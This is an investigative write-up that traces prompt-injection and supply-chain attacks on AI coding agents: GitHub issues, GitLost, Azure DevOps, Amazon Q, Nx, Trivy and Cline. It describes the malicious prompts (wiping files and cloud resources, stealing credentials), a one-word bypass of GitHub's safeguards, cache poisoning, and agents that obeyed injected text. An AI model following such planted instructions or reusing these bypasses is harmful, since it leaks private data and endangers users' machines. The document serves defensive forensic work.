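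Token scope is the strongest of these explanations because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention or on the model's judgement. With a token limited to `pacman`, the calls at steps 4 and 5 would have failed whatever Claude tried to do after reading the issue. But a developer who also wants help with private projects needs another token and has to keep the sessions separate. Invariant Labs considers token permissions too rigid and recommends its own product, Guardrails, to enforce rules like the one above. It has a commercial interest in this recommendation, and DevClass notes that such products are not a complete fix.

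GitHub's server can also reduce the risk, though not remove it. DevClass describes a proposed optional filter that would show the agent only text from people with push access to the repository. This would have kept the planted issue away from Claude, but it would also hide most bug reports from outsiders, which are a large part of the reason for having public issues. GitHub later added a similar option, called lockdown mode, for public repositories.

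Simon Willison, a programmer quoted by DevClass, calls the underlying problem a "lethal trifecta": the agent has access to private data, reads text from strangers, and can send information out. Removing any one of these would have prevented this leak. The owner can see what to change if the finding names these three abilities, but may think installing an update is enough if it says "a vulnerability in GitHub's MCP server".

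### GitLost: the same leak without a user

In July 2026, Noma Security published a similar attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows, in which an agent starts automatically when something happens in a repository. Levi explains in *GitLost* that a team writes the agent's instructions in a Markdown file and compiles that file into an ordinary GitHub workflow. The agent runs on Claude or GitHub Copilot.

The workflow in Levi's test started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and could post a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

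The researchers filed an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the README files of a public repository, `poc`, and a private one, `testlocal`, and posted their contents in a public comment.

GitHub's safeguards were supposed to prevent this, but Levi tried several variations of the text and found that adding the word "Additionally" got past them. Levi says the word made the model reframe its output instead of refusing. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes a reader who suggests, more specifically, that the word made a new instruction look like part of the current task. Both explanations are guesses. Levi doesn't give success rates with and without the word, so some of the difference could be luck.

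The first steps in tracing this leak are easier than in the Invariant Labs case. The comment is attached to the issue that caused it, and the workflow run shows which event triggered the run. Levi links to both as evidence. Assigning the issue also created a public event, so GH Archive may hold a copy of the issue's text from almost the moment the agent read it.

The investigator also has to find out who or what assigned the issue, since outsiders normally can't assign issues. If the project's maintainers assign issues by hand, one of them may have started the attack without knowing it.

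The comment contains the private text but doesn't prove which call fetched it. To establish that, the investigator needs the agent's log from the run. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists comprehensive logging as part of the design of Agentic Workflows, but a team has to save the log before it expires.

The attacker is "unauthenticated", as Levi puts it, only in the sense that they need no access to the organisation. GitHub requires an account to file an issue, so investigators have at least an account name to look up. An attacker who adjusts the wording until it works, as Levi did, may also leave a series of similar issues in the project. Finding none proves little, because the attacker could have practised in their own repository.

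Opinions also differ on what was at fault here. Levi calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights blames the configuration in the title of *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026). A workflow's standard token covers only the repository in which it runs, so someone had to give this agent wider access, which supports the second view. But Levi bypassed GitHub's own safeguards, and a team might reasonably have relied on them. An investigator should record the access the team granted and the safeguard that failed.

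### The hidden comment in Azure DevOps

Two weeks after GitLost, a third demonstration used a pull request as the carrier. It involved the MCP server for Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and managing software projects. *Invisible Ink* (2026) attributes the finding to Manifold Security, which published it on 21 July.

*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes an attack in which someone with access to one project opened a pull request and put instructions in an HTML comment in its description. The web page didn't show the comment, but the MCP server passed it to the agent when a developer asked for a review. The agent then accessed a pipeline (an automated build job) in a second project that was closed to the attacker, fetched confidential pages from that project's wiki and posted them to the attacker's pull request.

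Here the server did have a gap, because the tool that returned pull request descriptions did not use spotlighting, which marks outside text so that a model can more easily tell it from instructions. Microsoft already used spotlighting in the tools that returned pipeline and wiki content. Microsoft can close the gap itself, though the researchers caution that spotlighting makes an attack harder without ruling it out.

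As with a GitHub issue, an investigator needs the description's raw text, which Azure's API provides. The access records may look normal too, because the agent used the reviewer's permissions and the reviewer was allowed to read the wiki. The sequence of actions stands out, however, because the same account opens a wiki page in another project during a review and then posts the page's contents in the project under review. The one-repository rule would catch this if it compared projects as well as repositories.

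The attacker needed access to the first project, so investigators start with fewer suspects than they would on a public GitHub project.

### Fixes and known attacks

When Noma published GitLost, The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that the flaw had no code fix and that GitHub had not yet documented it. GitHub released Agentic Workflows for general use in the autumn. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), agents now have read-only access by default, and separate jobs with their own permissions make any changes. These protections don't cover workflows that give the agent direct write permission or add custom jobs.

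Read-only access would not have stopped GitLost. Levi's agent changed no files and only needed to read a private repository and post a comment. A team that uses the new defaults still has to check which repositories its agent can read and what it can post in public.

Underhill reports that Microsoft acknowledged the Azure DevOps problem and assessed the report, but Underhill does not mention a completed fix. An investigator would have to check whether the server version in use marks pull request descriptions as untrusted.

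All three cases are demonstrations, although secondary accounts can obscure this. Aviatrix, for example, calls the Azure DevOps finding an "incident". *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) reported in September that nobody had confirmed a real attack using GitLost. The accounts of the other two cases describe no outside victim either.

However, attackers are trying the general method. Microsoft (2026) observed prompt injection attempts in public repositories whose workflows used AI tools from several vendors. One attempt was an issue with instructions in an HTML comment. The 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo collected are of the same kind. An investigator who finds such an issue should look for comments, pull requests and workflow runs that followed it, and compare any text the agent published with the private files it could read.

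## From a released extension back to a commit: Amazon Q Developer

In July 2025, Amazon released a version of its coding assistant that contained an attacker's prompt to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. The assistant, Amazon Q Developer, is an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. Unlike the GitHub and Azure DevOps leaks, this was a real attack. Nobody published a session trace, so the people who reconstructed the attack worked backward from the released extension, using the project's public Git history and GH Archive.

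404 Media was the first to report the compromise, on 23 July, in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. The attacker told the outlet that they had inserted the code on 13 July and that Amazon had released it on 17 July. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, wanted to see the commits and published a reconstruction on mbgsec.

### From the release to the build script

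Amazon develops the extension in a public repository, `aws/aws-toolkit-vscode`, so anyone can list the commits between two releases. Bargury compared version 1.84.0, released on 17 July, with 1.83.0 and found commit 678851b. Its message describes a small fix to how the extension requests code suggestions, but the code instead changes the packaging script, which assembles the extension from the source files.

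The message was a copy of the one on another commit, d1959b9, by an account called atonaamz. Bargury found the same author date on both commits, although Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*, a copy of the post, mentions only the message. An investigator can search for such pairs:

```
git log --since=2025-06-01 --format='%at %s' | sort | uniq -d
```

This prints each combination of author time and message that occurs more than once. Some matches will be innocent, because copying a commit from one branch to another normally keeps its author time and message. But a copied commit usually changes the same files as the original, and these two commits changed different files.

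The security company Koi counted 67 lines of changes in commit 678851b. When the packaging script ran, the new code downloaded a file called `extensionNode.bk` from a tag named "stability" and saved it as `extensionNode.ts`, which runs when the extension starts. The build then compiled this replacement into the extension. Koi writes that the file came from a repository under the attacker's control, but the code in Koi's post names Amazon's repository, so a reviewer who checked the download address would have seen nothing unfamiliar.

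The function downloaded the file only if the path of the working folder contained "amazonq", which limited it to the Amazon Q extension, and a setting called `STAGE` was set to `prod`, which marks a build for release. Amazon's developers and automated tests therefore worked with the clean startup file, and the malicious one entered only the copy that went to users.

The same conditions can mislead an investigator, because the source code of 1.84.0 contains the downloader but not the prompt, and anyone who rebuilds the extension with ordinary settings gets a harmless copy. To see what users received, the investigator has to unpack the published extension, which is a zip file. Amazon has withdrawn that version, but the AWS bulletin *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) gives its SHA-256 checksum, which anyone who saved a copy can use to confirm that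 they have the right file.

### From the tag to the prompt

Someone had deleted the "stability" tag by the time Bargury looked. GH Archive's record of the tag's creation includes the account name aws-toolkit-automation but no commit. Bargury used hashes from the archive to find 1294b38, a commit by lkmanka58 with the message "fix(amazonq): Shut it down".

The commit changed one command in `extensionNode.bk`. The original command only printed the current folder. The new one started Q's command-line program, an agent that can run commands on the user's machine, with settings to trust all tools and ask no questions. The prompt instructed the agent to return the computer to a "near-factory state", beginning with the user's home folder, and then to use any AWS accounts it found on the machine to delete cloud servers, stored data and user accounts.

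The times don't quite match. GitHub recorded the tag at 19:41 UTC, but the timeline puts the prompt commit at 20:10. Either someone later moved the tag, or the commit already existed and its recorded time is misleading. The packaging script looked up the tag by name, so on 17 July it would have fetched whatever the tag pointed to that day.

The released extension is therefore better evidence than the tag of what users received. The malicious function in Koi's post has the one- and two-letter variable names that build tools produce when they compress code, which suggests that Koi took it from the released package. The function's prompt opens with the same words that Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* quotes from the commit.

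| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 07:52 | lkmanka58 files an issue that calls Amazon Q deceptive |
| 13 July, 19:26 | Commit efee962, by atonaamz, adds the harmless `extensionNode.bk` |
| 13 July, 19:41 | aws-toolkit-automation creates the "stability" tag |
| 13 July, 20:10 | Commit 1294b38 puts the prompt in the file |
| 13 July, 20:30 | Commit 678851b adds the downloader to the main branch |
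| 17 July, 20:29 | Amazon releases version 1.84.0 |
| 18 July, 23:21 | A pull request reverses 678851b |
| 19 July, 03:58 | Amazon releases version 1.85.0 |
| 23 July, 14:02 | 404 Media publishes its story |
| 24 July, 01:00 | AWS publishes its first bulletin |

Version 1.84.0 was the newest release for about 31 hours. Koi's figure of five days is closer to the time between the malicious commit and its removal. *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (Toulas, 2025) dates version 1.85.0 to 24 July, after researchers had alerted Amazon, but the release record dates it to 19 July.

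AWS evidently knew about the problem before the press did. The pull request that removed the downloader had three reviewers, which Bargury found unusual for the project. Tom's Hardware reports that AWS also changed its guidelines for managing contributions on 18 July. AWS dates its first bulletin to 6 p.m. Pacific time on 23 July, about 11 hours after the 404 Media story.

### How the attacker could write to the repository

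In the updated bulletin, AWS explains that the configuration of its build service, CodeBuild, contained a GitHub token with excessive permissions. The attacker used this token to commit the malicious code, which Amazon's release process automatically included in the next version.

A second bulletin, AWS-2025-016, explains how the attacker got the token. CodeBuild can start a build when someone opens a pull request, before any maintainer approves or merges it. The build runs the code in that pull request, and CodeBuild's GitHub token is in the memory of the same environment. According to AWS (2025), an attacker could open a pull request with code that copied the memory, and then find the token in the copy.

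Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had reported this weakness to AWS. While investigating, AWS found that an attacker had already used it against two repositories, those for the Visual Studio Code extension and the AWS SDK for .NET, a programming library.

The attacker needed a pull request only to run code on the build machine. With the token, they could commit 678851b directly. Many accounts instead describe Amazon reviewing and merging a malicious pull request. The Stack quotes the AWS commentator Corey Quinn: "A hacker submitted a PR. It got merged." Koi asks who reviewed the pull request and how it got through.

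The mistake matters because it leads to the wrong fix. Stricter review of pull requests would not have stopped someone who could commit directly to the main branch. Matt Moore of the security company Chainguard suggested better measures to The Stack, including short-lived credentials and branch protection, which can block direct commits. The correction doesn't excuse Amazon, because the downloader was on the main branch for four days and a check of all the commits in the release could have caught it.

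AWS added protection to CodeBuild against memory copying but still advises customers not to build strangers' pull requests automatically, because the code in a build can reach anything the build environment can. AWS recommends that customers search GitHub's logs for unusual activity by CodeBuild's credentials to find out whether an attacker has used this route. If a token normally just fetches code and reports test results, a commit made with it would be unusual.

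### CodeBreach

The Amazon Q attack led researchers at Wiz to examine CodeBuild, the build service involved, and in August 2025 they took over another AWS repository through it. Wiz's *CodeBreach*, published in January 2026, describes four AWS repositories that automatically built pull requests from GitHub accounts on an approved list.

Each list contained account numbers separated by a vertical bar. CodeBuild treated the list as a search pattern that could match any part of an account number. For example, with invented numbers, the list `123456|654321` would also accept account 226123456, because that number contains 123456. The safe form is `^(123456|654321)$`, where `^` and `$` require the whole number to match.

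GitHub assigns account numbers in order, about 200,000 a day, so a number ending in a particular six digits comes up about every five days. When a suitable number was about 100 places away, Wiz created 200 GitHub apps at once, each with its own account, and one of those accounts received the number.

Wiz used that account to open a pull request that fixed a real bug and also added a software package. The package ran during the build and read the GitHub token from memory. AWS had added protection against such memory reads after the Amazon Q attack but had overlooked one process.

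The token belonged to an automation account with full control of the AWS SDK for JavaScript, a library that Wiz found in 66% of cloud environments. Wiz used the token to make one of its own accounts an administrator, then stopped and reported the problem on 25 August. AWS corrected the filters within 48 hours.

AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) attributes the problem to the four projects' settings, not to CodeBuild. That is fair for the filters, but CodeBuild kept the token in memory by default, and AWS strengthened the service's own protections after Wiz's report. AWS also checked its logs and found that nobody else had exploited the filters.

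CodeBreach makes the rest of AWS's account more credible, although it doesn't identify the Amazon Q attacker's pull request. It shows that a stranger could use a pull request to gain administrator rights in an AWS repository, which fits the attacker's claim of receiving "admin credentials on a silver platter". It also suggests why the original pull request is hard to find. Wiz's own pull request looked like an ordinary bug fix, and Wiz challenges readers to work out which of its commits triggered the build. The Stack describes a variation in which the attacker adds a malicious commit, waits for the build to run and removes the commit with a force-push.

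### Whether the prompt ran on users' machines

AWS revised its account within two days. In its first bulletin, preserved in a repost, AWS said the issue "did not affect any production services or end-users". In its 25 July update, it admitted that the malicious code had reached users but said the code "was unsuccessful in executing due to a syntax error". AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) quotes an intermediate version, in which AWS credits "deeper forensic analysis" with finding the commit.

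Wiz, by contrast, says in *CodeBreach* that the payload ran on users' machines and failed because of a typo. NVD's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database with text supplied by Amazon, also says the code ran. iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running* reports that the attacker told 404 Media the code couldn't wipe anyone's machine.

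| Account | Did the injected code run? | Did Q receive the prompt? | Reason for the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, 25 July | No | No | A syntax error |
| NVD | Yes, when the extension started | No | A syntax error in the call to Q |
| Wiz | Yes | No | A typo |
| The attacker | Not stated | Not stated | They made it not to work |

AWS and Wiz seem to disagree mainly about what counts as running the code. Most likely, the extension started normally and the injected function tried to launch Q, but the launch command was faulty. An error in the extension's own code would normally have broken the build or kept the extension from starting. A faulty launch command would also explain why The Stack reported that the prompt was visible on customers' machines, since security software can record the text of a command that fails.

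Wiz calls the July command "incorrect" without saying why. It may have been missing the word `chat`, which appeared before the same two settings in the command for Q used in a similar attack a month later. Neither AWS nor Wiz confirms this explanation, but running both commands with a harmless prompt on a July 2025 version of Q could test it.

Quinn doubts AWS's assurance that no customer resources were affected. The prompt told the agent to record its deletions in a file on the user's machine, and Amazon couldn't have inspected all those machines. But Amazon wouldn't have needed to inspect them if the command was faulty on every machine. Any agent that did start would also have sent requests to Amazon's servers, where AWS could have looked for them, but the bulletin mentions only an inspection of the code.

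We can't tell from the code whether the attacker made the error on purpose. Someone who studied Amazon's build scripts this carefully could easily have tested a single command, which supports the attacker's story. But anyone whose attack failed has a reason to claim the failure was deliberate. Either way, the attacker was right that they could have done real damage, because the extension could have run deletion commands directly or installed software to steal passwords.

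None of the technical accounts describes a safeguard that stopped the prompt, although OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025), an AI-generated entry, credits "safeguards" with preventing harm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) is closer to the evidence in calling the case a near miss that depended on a defect in the payload.

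The OECD also says the release exposed nearly a million users. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) gives more than 964,000, but this is the total number of installations since the extension first appeared. Nobody has published a number for version 1.84.0.

### What remains unresolved

The largest remaining gap is that the pull request used to take the token has not been identified. SC Media dates it to 13 July, while the attacker dated it to late June. In a follow-up post, mbgsec reports that Bargury found no deleted pull requests from June. The pull request may still be on GitHub under another account's name, with its malicious commit removed. A search should therefore cover every pull request to the two repositories from June to mid-July, along with pushes to the forks they came from.

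The role of atonaamz is also unclear. Bargury initially asked whether atonaamz was a bystander whose work the attacker used as cover, and later told The Stack that the attacker had taken over a file "created by someone else". The attacker may instead have written efee962 too and put atonaamz's name on it, which Git allows. This has some support, because the file appeared on a Sunday, 44 minutes before the prompt, with a harmless command exactly where the malicious one would go.

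GH Archive may be able to settle the matter, because push events in July 2025 still listed individual commits. This query looks for the accounts that pushed the three commits:

```sql
SELECT created_at, actor.login AS pushed_by, repo.name AS repository,
  JSON_EXTRACT_SCALAR(payload, '$.ref') AS branch_or_tag
FROM `githubarchive.day.20250713`
WHERE type = 'PushEvent'
  AND REGEXP_CONTAINS(payload, r'"(efee962|1294b38|678851b)')
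ORDER BY created_at
```

If aws-toolkit-automation pushed all three commits, the author names would be weak evidence of who wrote them. If atonaamz pushed efee962, either the account's owner added the file or someone else had access to the account.

It is also unclear who created the tag. Its record gives the "pusher type" as `user`. GitHub uses this field to distinguish accounts from deploy keys, which are login keys for a single repository. Bargury concluded from it that a person had triggered the automation by hand, but an attacker with the automation account's token could have created the tag directly and left the same record.

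A month earlier, on 13 June, the attacker, lkmanka58, had created a repository called `code_whisperer`, after the former name of Amazon's assistant, and used it to try to gain access to an AWS role of the same name. This doesn't show that the attempt succeeded or was connected to the stolen token.

Bargury also asked AWS how far the token's permissions extended, how long its repositories had been vulnerable, and what it had asked GitHub to delete. He suspected that the weakness affected more than the two repositories AWS had named. *CodeBreach* later found four more that an attacker could have taken over because of a different mistake in their settings. AWS hasn't explained what, if anything, the attacker did with access to the .NET library.

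Later publications don't fill these gaps. Wiz's January 2026 article confirms that the attack began with a pull request but doesn't identify which one, and the August 2026 threat analysis still relies on AWS's bulletins.

### When software starts the agent itself

In Invariant Labs' demonstration, the agent was already working for its user when it read a stranger's instruction in an issue. In the Amazon Q attack, the extension's code tried to start a new agent with the destructive prompt as its task. Even a model that perfectly separated its user's requests from text in files would have treated this prompt as a request. It could have refused because the task was harmful, but not because the instruction came from an untrusted document.

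An investigator therefore must find out which program started the agent. On a developer's machine, a log of running programs might show that the editor launched Q. A session trace, if one exists, would begin with a request that the developer never typed. Searching the open project for poisoned text would find nothing, because the prompt came with the extension. The attack differs in this respect from a later flaw, disclosed in AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), that let a project's configuration files run commands.

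Two later attacks also used agents already installed on developers' machines.

| | Amazon Q, July 2025 | Nx, August 2025 | Trivy extension, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Official editor extension | npm packages | Official editor extension |
| When it tried to start an agent | When the extension loaded | During installation | When the developer opened a project |
| Agents | Q | Claude, Gemini and Q | Claude, Codex, Gemini, Copilot and Kiro |
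| Task | Delete files and cloud resources | List sensitive files | Collect and send out credentials |
| Known result | The command failed | Some agents complied | No confirmed theft by an agent |

Nx is a build tool with about six million installations a week. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) gives the maintainers' account of an attack on it. The attacker put shell commands in a pull request's title, and a workflow ran them with access to the repository. The attacker used that access to steal the project's npm publishing token and released malicious packages, which remained available for four hours. The packages lacked the signature that Nx's release process adds, so the maintainers knew they had been published outside that process and worked backward from the stolen token.

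The Nx attack provides the best figures on how agents respond to such prompts. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* analysed data from more than 1,000 of the roughly 1,700 users whose secrets leaked. About half had at least one of the three agents installed. Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests, and the agents extracted data in fewer than a quarter of cases. The 20,000 leaked files contained fewer than 100 unique valid secrets. The ordinary malicious code in the packages was far more effective because it took login tokens without needing an agent.

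Semgrep's *Security Alert* recommends searching Claude Code's saved transcripts for the opening words of the Nx prompt. A match shows that the prompt reached Claude, and the rest of the transcript should show whether Claude complied. With the default settings, this works only for the first 30 days.

In the third case, an attacker stole publishing credentials from Aqua Security, the company behind the security scanner Trivy, through a workflow that ran code from a pull request. The attacker then published a malicious version of Trivy's editor extension. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) describes a prompt of about 2,000 words that presented stealing credentials as a legally required investigation. A second version told the agent to upload its findings to a new repository called `posture-report-trivy` in the developer's own GitHub account. Cohen found no public repositories with that name.

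The refusals in the Nx attack show that Cohen's claim that coding agents running without permission checks simply carry out such requests is too strong. Claude Code also rejected hostile instructions in a replaced CLAUDE.md file during the same campaign as the Trivy attack, but those instructions came from a pull request it was reviewing.

Bargury's method of comparing commits would not have found the Trivy prompt. According to a summary of van der Zee and Burckhardt's *Unauthorized AI Agent Execution Code Published to OpenVSX*, the malicious code was never in the project's public repository. An investigator would have to compare the published extension with one built from the source.

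The records also differ on which versions are affected. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-28353* (2026) lists only 1.8.12 and says no other affected version is known, but GCVE's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) describes malicious code in 1.8.12 and 1.8.13. Anyone who installed either version should replace the credentials on that machine.

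## From a published package back to an issue title: Cline

In February 2026, an attacker published a version of Cline, an open-source coding agent, that installed a second agent on users' machines. As with the malicious Trivy extension, the project's public repository never contained the added code, so an investigator has to work back through the npm registry and Cline's automated jobs. The attack appears to have started with the title of a GitHub issue opened 20 days before the release.

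The release, cline@2.3.0, appeared on npm at 11:26 UTC on 17 February. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), it differed from version 2.2.3 by one added line, which installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, whenever someone installed Cline's command-line program. Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, about eight hours later. The attack didn't affect Cline's code-editor extensions.

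Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites the security company StepSecurity's estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The headline of LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) counts each download as a separate machine, but one machine can download a package several times, and automated build systems download packages too.

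### From the package to the token

Cline deprecated version 2.3.0, so npm showed users a warning but still let them download it. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* found the package file and its metadata still available, which let outsiders compare it with the previous version:

```
npm diff --diff=cline@2.2.3 --diff=cline@2.3.0
```

This command prints the differences without running either version's install scripts.

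The repository has no version 2.3.0; its release tags go from 2.2.3 on 16 February to 2.4.0 the next day. The registry's metadata, which appears in mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript*, shows that someone used the npm account `clinebotorg` to upload a finished package file from a folder called `/workspaces/new/`. The metadata doesn't include a Git commit. The folder is a small lead. GitHub's hosted development machines keep projects under `/workspaces` by default, so if the attacker used one, GitHub may have a record of who started it. However, many other development setups use the same folder name.

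StepSecurity considers the user account a strong sign of an unauthorised release, because an automated job had published earlier versions with a signed record of their source. The sign may be weaker than that suggests, because *Clinejection*, by security researcher Khan (2026), reproduces a letter in which Cline says its own accounts published all 41 npm versions between 21 December and 9 February. The missing commit and tag are better evidence, and Cline has confirmed that the attacker used a stolen publishing token, which it thought it had revoked eight days earlier.

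### From the token to the build cache

Cline's nightly release workflow, which published a test version at about 02:00 UTC, had access to the token. The token could also publish ordinary releases, because Cline used the same npm package for both. Khan points out that the nightly tokens for two extension marketplaces had the same weakness, so an attacker who stole them could have reached millions of users of Cline's editor extension.

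Outsiders couldn't edit the nightly job, but it loaded files from a cache. To save time, a workflow can store its downloaded packages under a key computed from the project's list of dependencies. A later run that computes the same key restores those files. All workflows that run on a project's main branch share this cache, even those whose own steps never use it. An attacker who can run commands in one job can therefore use cache poisoning to leave files for a more privileged job to load.

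GitHub doesn't let a workflow overwrite an existing cache entry, so the attacker has to remove the genuine one first. When a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB, GitHub deletes the least recently used entries. An attacker can fill the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the genuine entries, then save poisoned ones under the same keys. GitHub used to delete old entries once every 24 hours, but since November 2025 it has deleted them immediately, so an attacker can now do all this in a single run.

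Khan had earlier released Cacheract, a tool that demonstrates this technique. It adds its code to the clean-up step of the standard component that downloads a project's source. If the altered step is faulty, it fails without printing anything, which rarely happens otherwise. Khan found such failures in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February.

The failures are good evidence that someone tampered with the cache, but they don't show when the attacker took the token. They occur when the attacker's code malfunctions, and a run in which the code worked could have looked normal, so an investigator should also examine the successful nightly runs from those days and the days before.

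### From the cache to the triage agent

On 21 December 2025, Cline added a workflow that started Claude whenever someone opened an issue. Any GitHub account could trigger it, and Claude could run shell commands. The workflow inserted the issue's title directly into the prompt, so a stranger's text reached the model as part of the maintainers' request. In the GitHub MCP demonstration, by contrast, the issue arrived as a tool result.

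The workflow's permissions looked modest. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), it could only read the repository and write to issues. The only secret it used directly was a key for Anthropic's service. Someone reviewing this access could easily have missed the workflow's only connection to the release tokens, which was a cache it shared with the nightly job.

Khan tested the weakness in a copy of the repository. The issue title told Claude to install a helper package first and then carry on with the triage. The package's install script ran during installation, so Claude had no opportunity to inspect it beforehand.

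Claude installed the package in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many attempts there were. Khan also reports no control runs, but that matters less than usual because Claude would have had no reason to install this package if the title hadn't mentioned it.

### The issue titled "user error"

*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reconstructs the attack from GH Archive. An account called `glthub-actions`, with an "l" in place of the first "i", forked Cline's repository at 03:39 UTC on 28 January. Twelve minutes later it opened issue #8904. Its title began "Performance Issue" and contained an instruction for Claude to install a helper from commit b181e04.

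The install address named Cline's official repository, even though the commit was in the attacker's fork. This was possible because GitHub stores a project and its forks together. The commit's install script downloaded a second script from a gist and ran it.

By 03:56:52, about five and a half minutes after the issue opened, its title had changed to "user error". According to Bargury's timeline, the attacker closed the issue at that time. The body was an ordinary bug report form containing little more than the words "Performance Issue". A maintainer scanning the closed issues would have seen what looked like a mistaken report that the user had withdrawn.

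GitHub normally records title changes lower on the issue's page, so a careful reader could at first have found the original title there. The issue was gone by the time Bargury investigated, but GH Archive still had the title from 03:51.

Changing the issue's title after it triggered the workflow wouldn't have changed Claude's prompt, even if the job hadn't started yet. GitHub gives a workflow the issue's details as they were at the triggering event.

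The archive's record from 03:56:52 may contain a further clue. The copy in mbgsec's transcript describes it as "labeled", not closed. Outsiders normally can't label issues in someone else's project, so a maintainer or an automated job probably added the label. Two ordinary issues in the same collection received labels about three minutes after opening, as one would expect if a workflow was adding them. This query would show which account labelled #8904:

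```sql
SELECT created_at, actor.login AS account,
  JSON_EXTRACT_SCALAR(payload, '$.action') AS action,
  JSON_EXTRACT_SCALAR(payload, '$.issue.title') AS title
FROM `githubarchive.day.20260128`
WHERE type = 'IssuesEvent'
  AND repo.name = 'cline/cline'
  AND JSON_EXTRACT_SCALAR(payload, '$.issue.number') = '8904'
ORDER BY created_at
```

If an automation account added the label, a workflow processed the issue, possibly the triage workflow. But the label wouldn't show whether Claude installed the package.

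### Where the matching text came from

The attacker opened the issue 12 days before Khan published the vulnerability on 9 February, yet its title closely resembled Khan's test text. Khan's tests were already public, which explains the resemblance. On 2 January, Khan opened test issues in a copy of Cline's repository from the account `Dev11940518`. In several, Khan told Claude to install a package named `cline-agent-helper`, and in later ones to install from a particular commit.

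Khan confirmed that this repository had been public "until recently". Issue #8904 used the same invented package name and method, so the attacker almost certainly copied both from the repository. Bargury thinks the attacker was watching Khan's public activity, but no record shows how they found the repository.

Cline removed the triage workflow, and the caching in its release jobs, about half an hour after Khan's post appeared. Nobody could have used this route on 17 February, eight days after the post, so if the attacker stole the token through the cache, they already had it by then. Some accounts put the theft after the disclosure. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days later.

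### How strong each link is

| Link | Published evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2.3.0 to the stolen token | npm metadata and Cline's confirmation | Strong |
| Token to the nightly job | The job could read the token, but no log shows the theft | Probable |
| Nightly job to a poisoned cache | Failed steps that match Cacheract's known fault | Strong for tampering, weaker for theft |
| Poisoned cache to the triage workflow | A shared cache and Khan's successful tests | Probable |
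| Triage workflow to issue #8904 | The original title and the commit it named | Strong for an attempt, unproven for success |
| Author of the issue to the publisher of 2.3.0 | No direct evidence | Weak |

Khan and Bargury disagree about the entry point. Khan calls the triage workflow the most obvious path but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it. Bargury's first post, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, says that #8904 "is confirmed" as the way in. The archived title makes the case stronger than Khan's evidence alone does, but "confirmed" is an overstatement because nobody has shown what Claude did with the title.

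The log of the triage run could help. It would have been three weeks old when Bargury investigated on 18 February, and GitHub keeps logs for 90 days by default. Any signed-in user can read a public project's logs unless someone has deleted them. None of the published accounts quotes this log, and no published record links the run to the stolen token.

Even the log might not show Claude's commands, since Khan had to turn on extra logging in the test copy. Cline told Khan on 10 February that it was reviewing past workflow activity, but doesn't appear to have published its findings. Its post-mortem describes what an attacker "could" do at each step.

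The dates are also consistent with another entry point. If #8904 poisoned the cache on 28 January, the nightly job would have loaded the poisoned files at about 02:00 the next day. The first failures Khan reports are from 31 January, so either the attacker's code ran on the previous two nights without a visible fault, or someone poisoned the cache later.

The same account opened more issues until 31 January, the last being #8990, and one of these may have succeeded where #8904 failed. A search for "npm install" in one set of saved archive records found no other attack title, but a later attempt could have used different wording.

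The evidence about who published the package is weaker still. On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working npm and Open VSX tokens for Cline. The claim about the npm token was right, but Khan's account doesn't connect the sender to `glthub-actions`. The person who filed the issue may have published the package or passed the token to someone else.

Bargury believes the attacker was a researcher hunting for security bugs, because the payload was harmless and the same account had tested a New Relic project that invited such research. That is a reasonable guess about motive, but it doesn't identify who published the package.

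### Why the stolen token still worked

Khan reported the vulnerability privately on 1 January and made three more attempts to reach Cline. Cline acknowledges that it didn't act on the report until the public disclosure on 9 February. It then removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. It replaced the tokens for the two extension marketplaces, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active.

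Cline checked its work on npm's token page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one. According to npm, users can see and revoke their tokens on their own account page, or list them with `npm token list`. A team therefore has to check every account that can publish its packages.

The team can check more directly by trying the old token. GitHub doesn't let anyone read back a stored secret, but a trusted workflow that still has the old token can run `npm whoami` with it, which only reports the account name. The command should fail once npm has revoked the token. The team has to run it before overwriting the stored secret.

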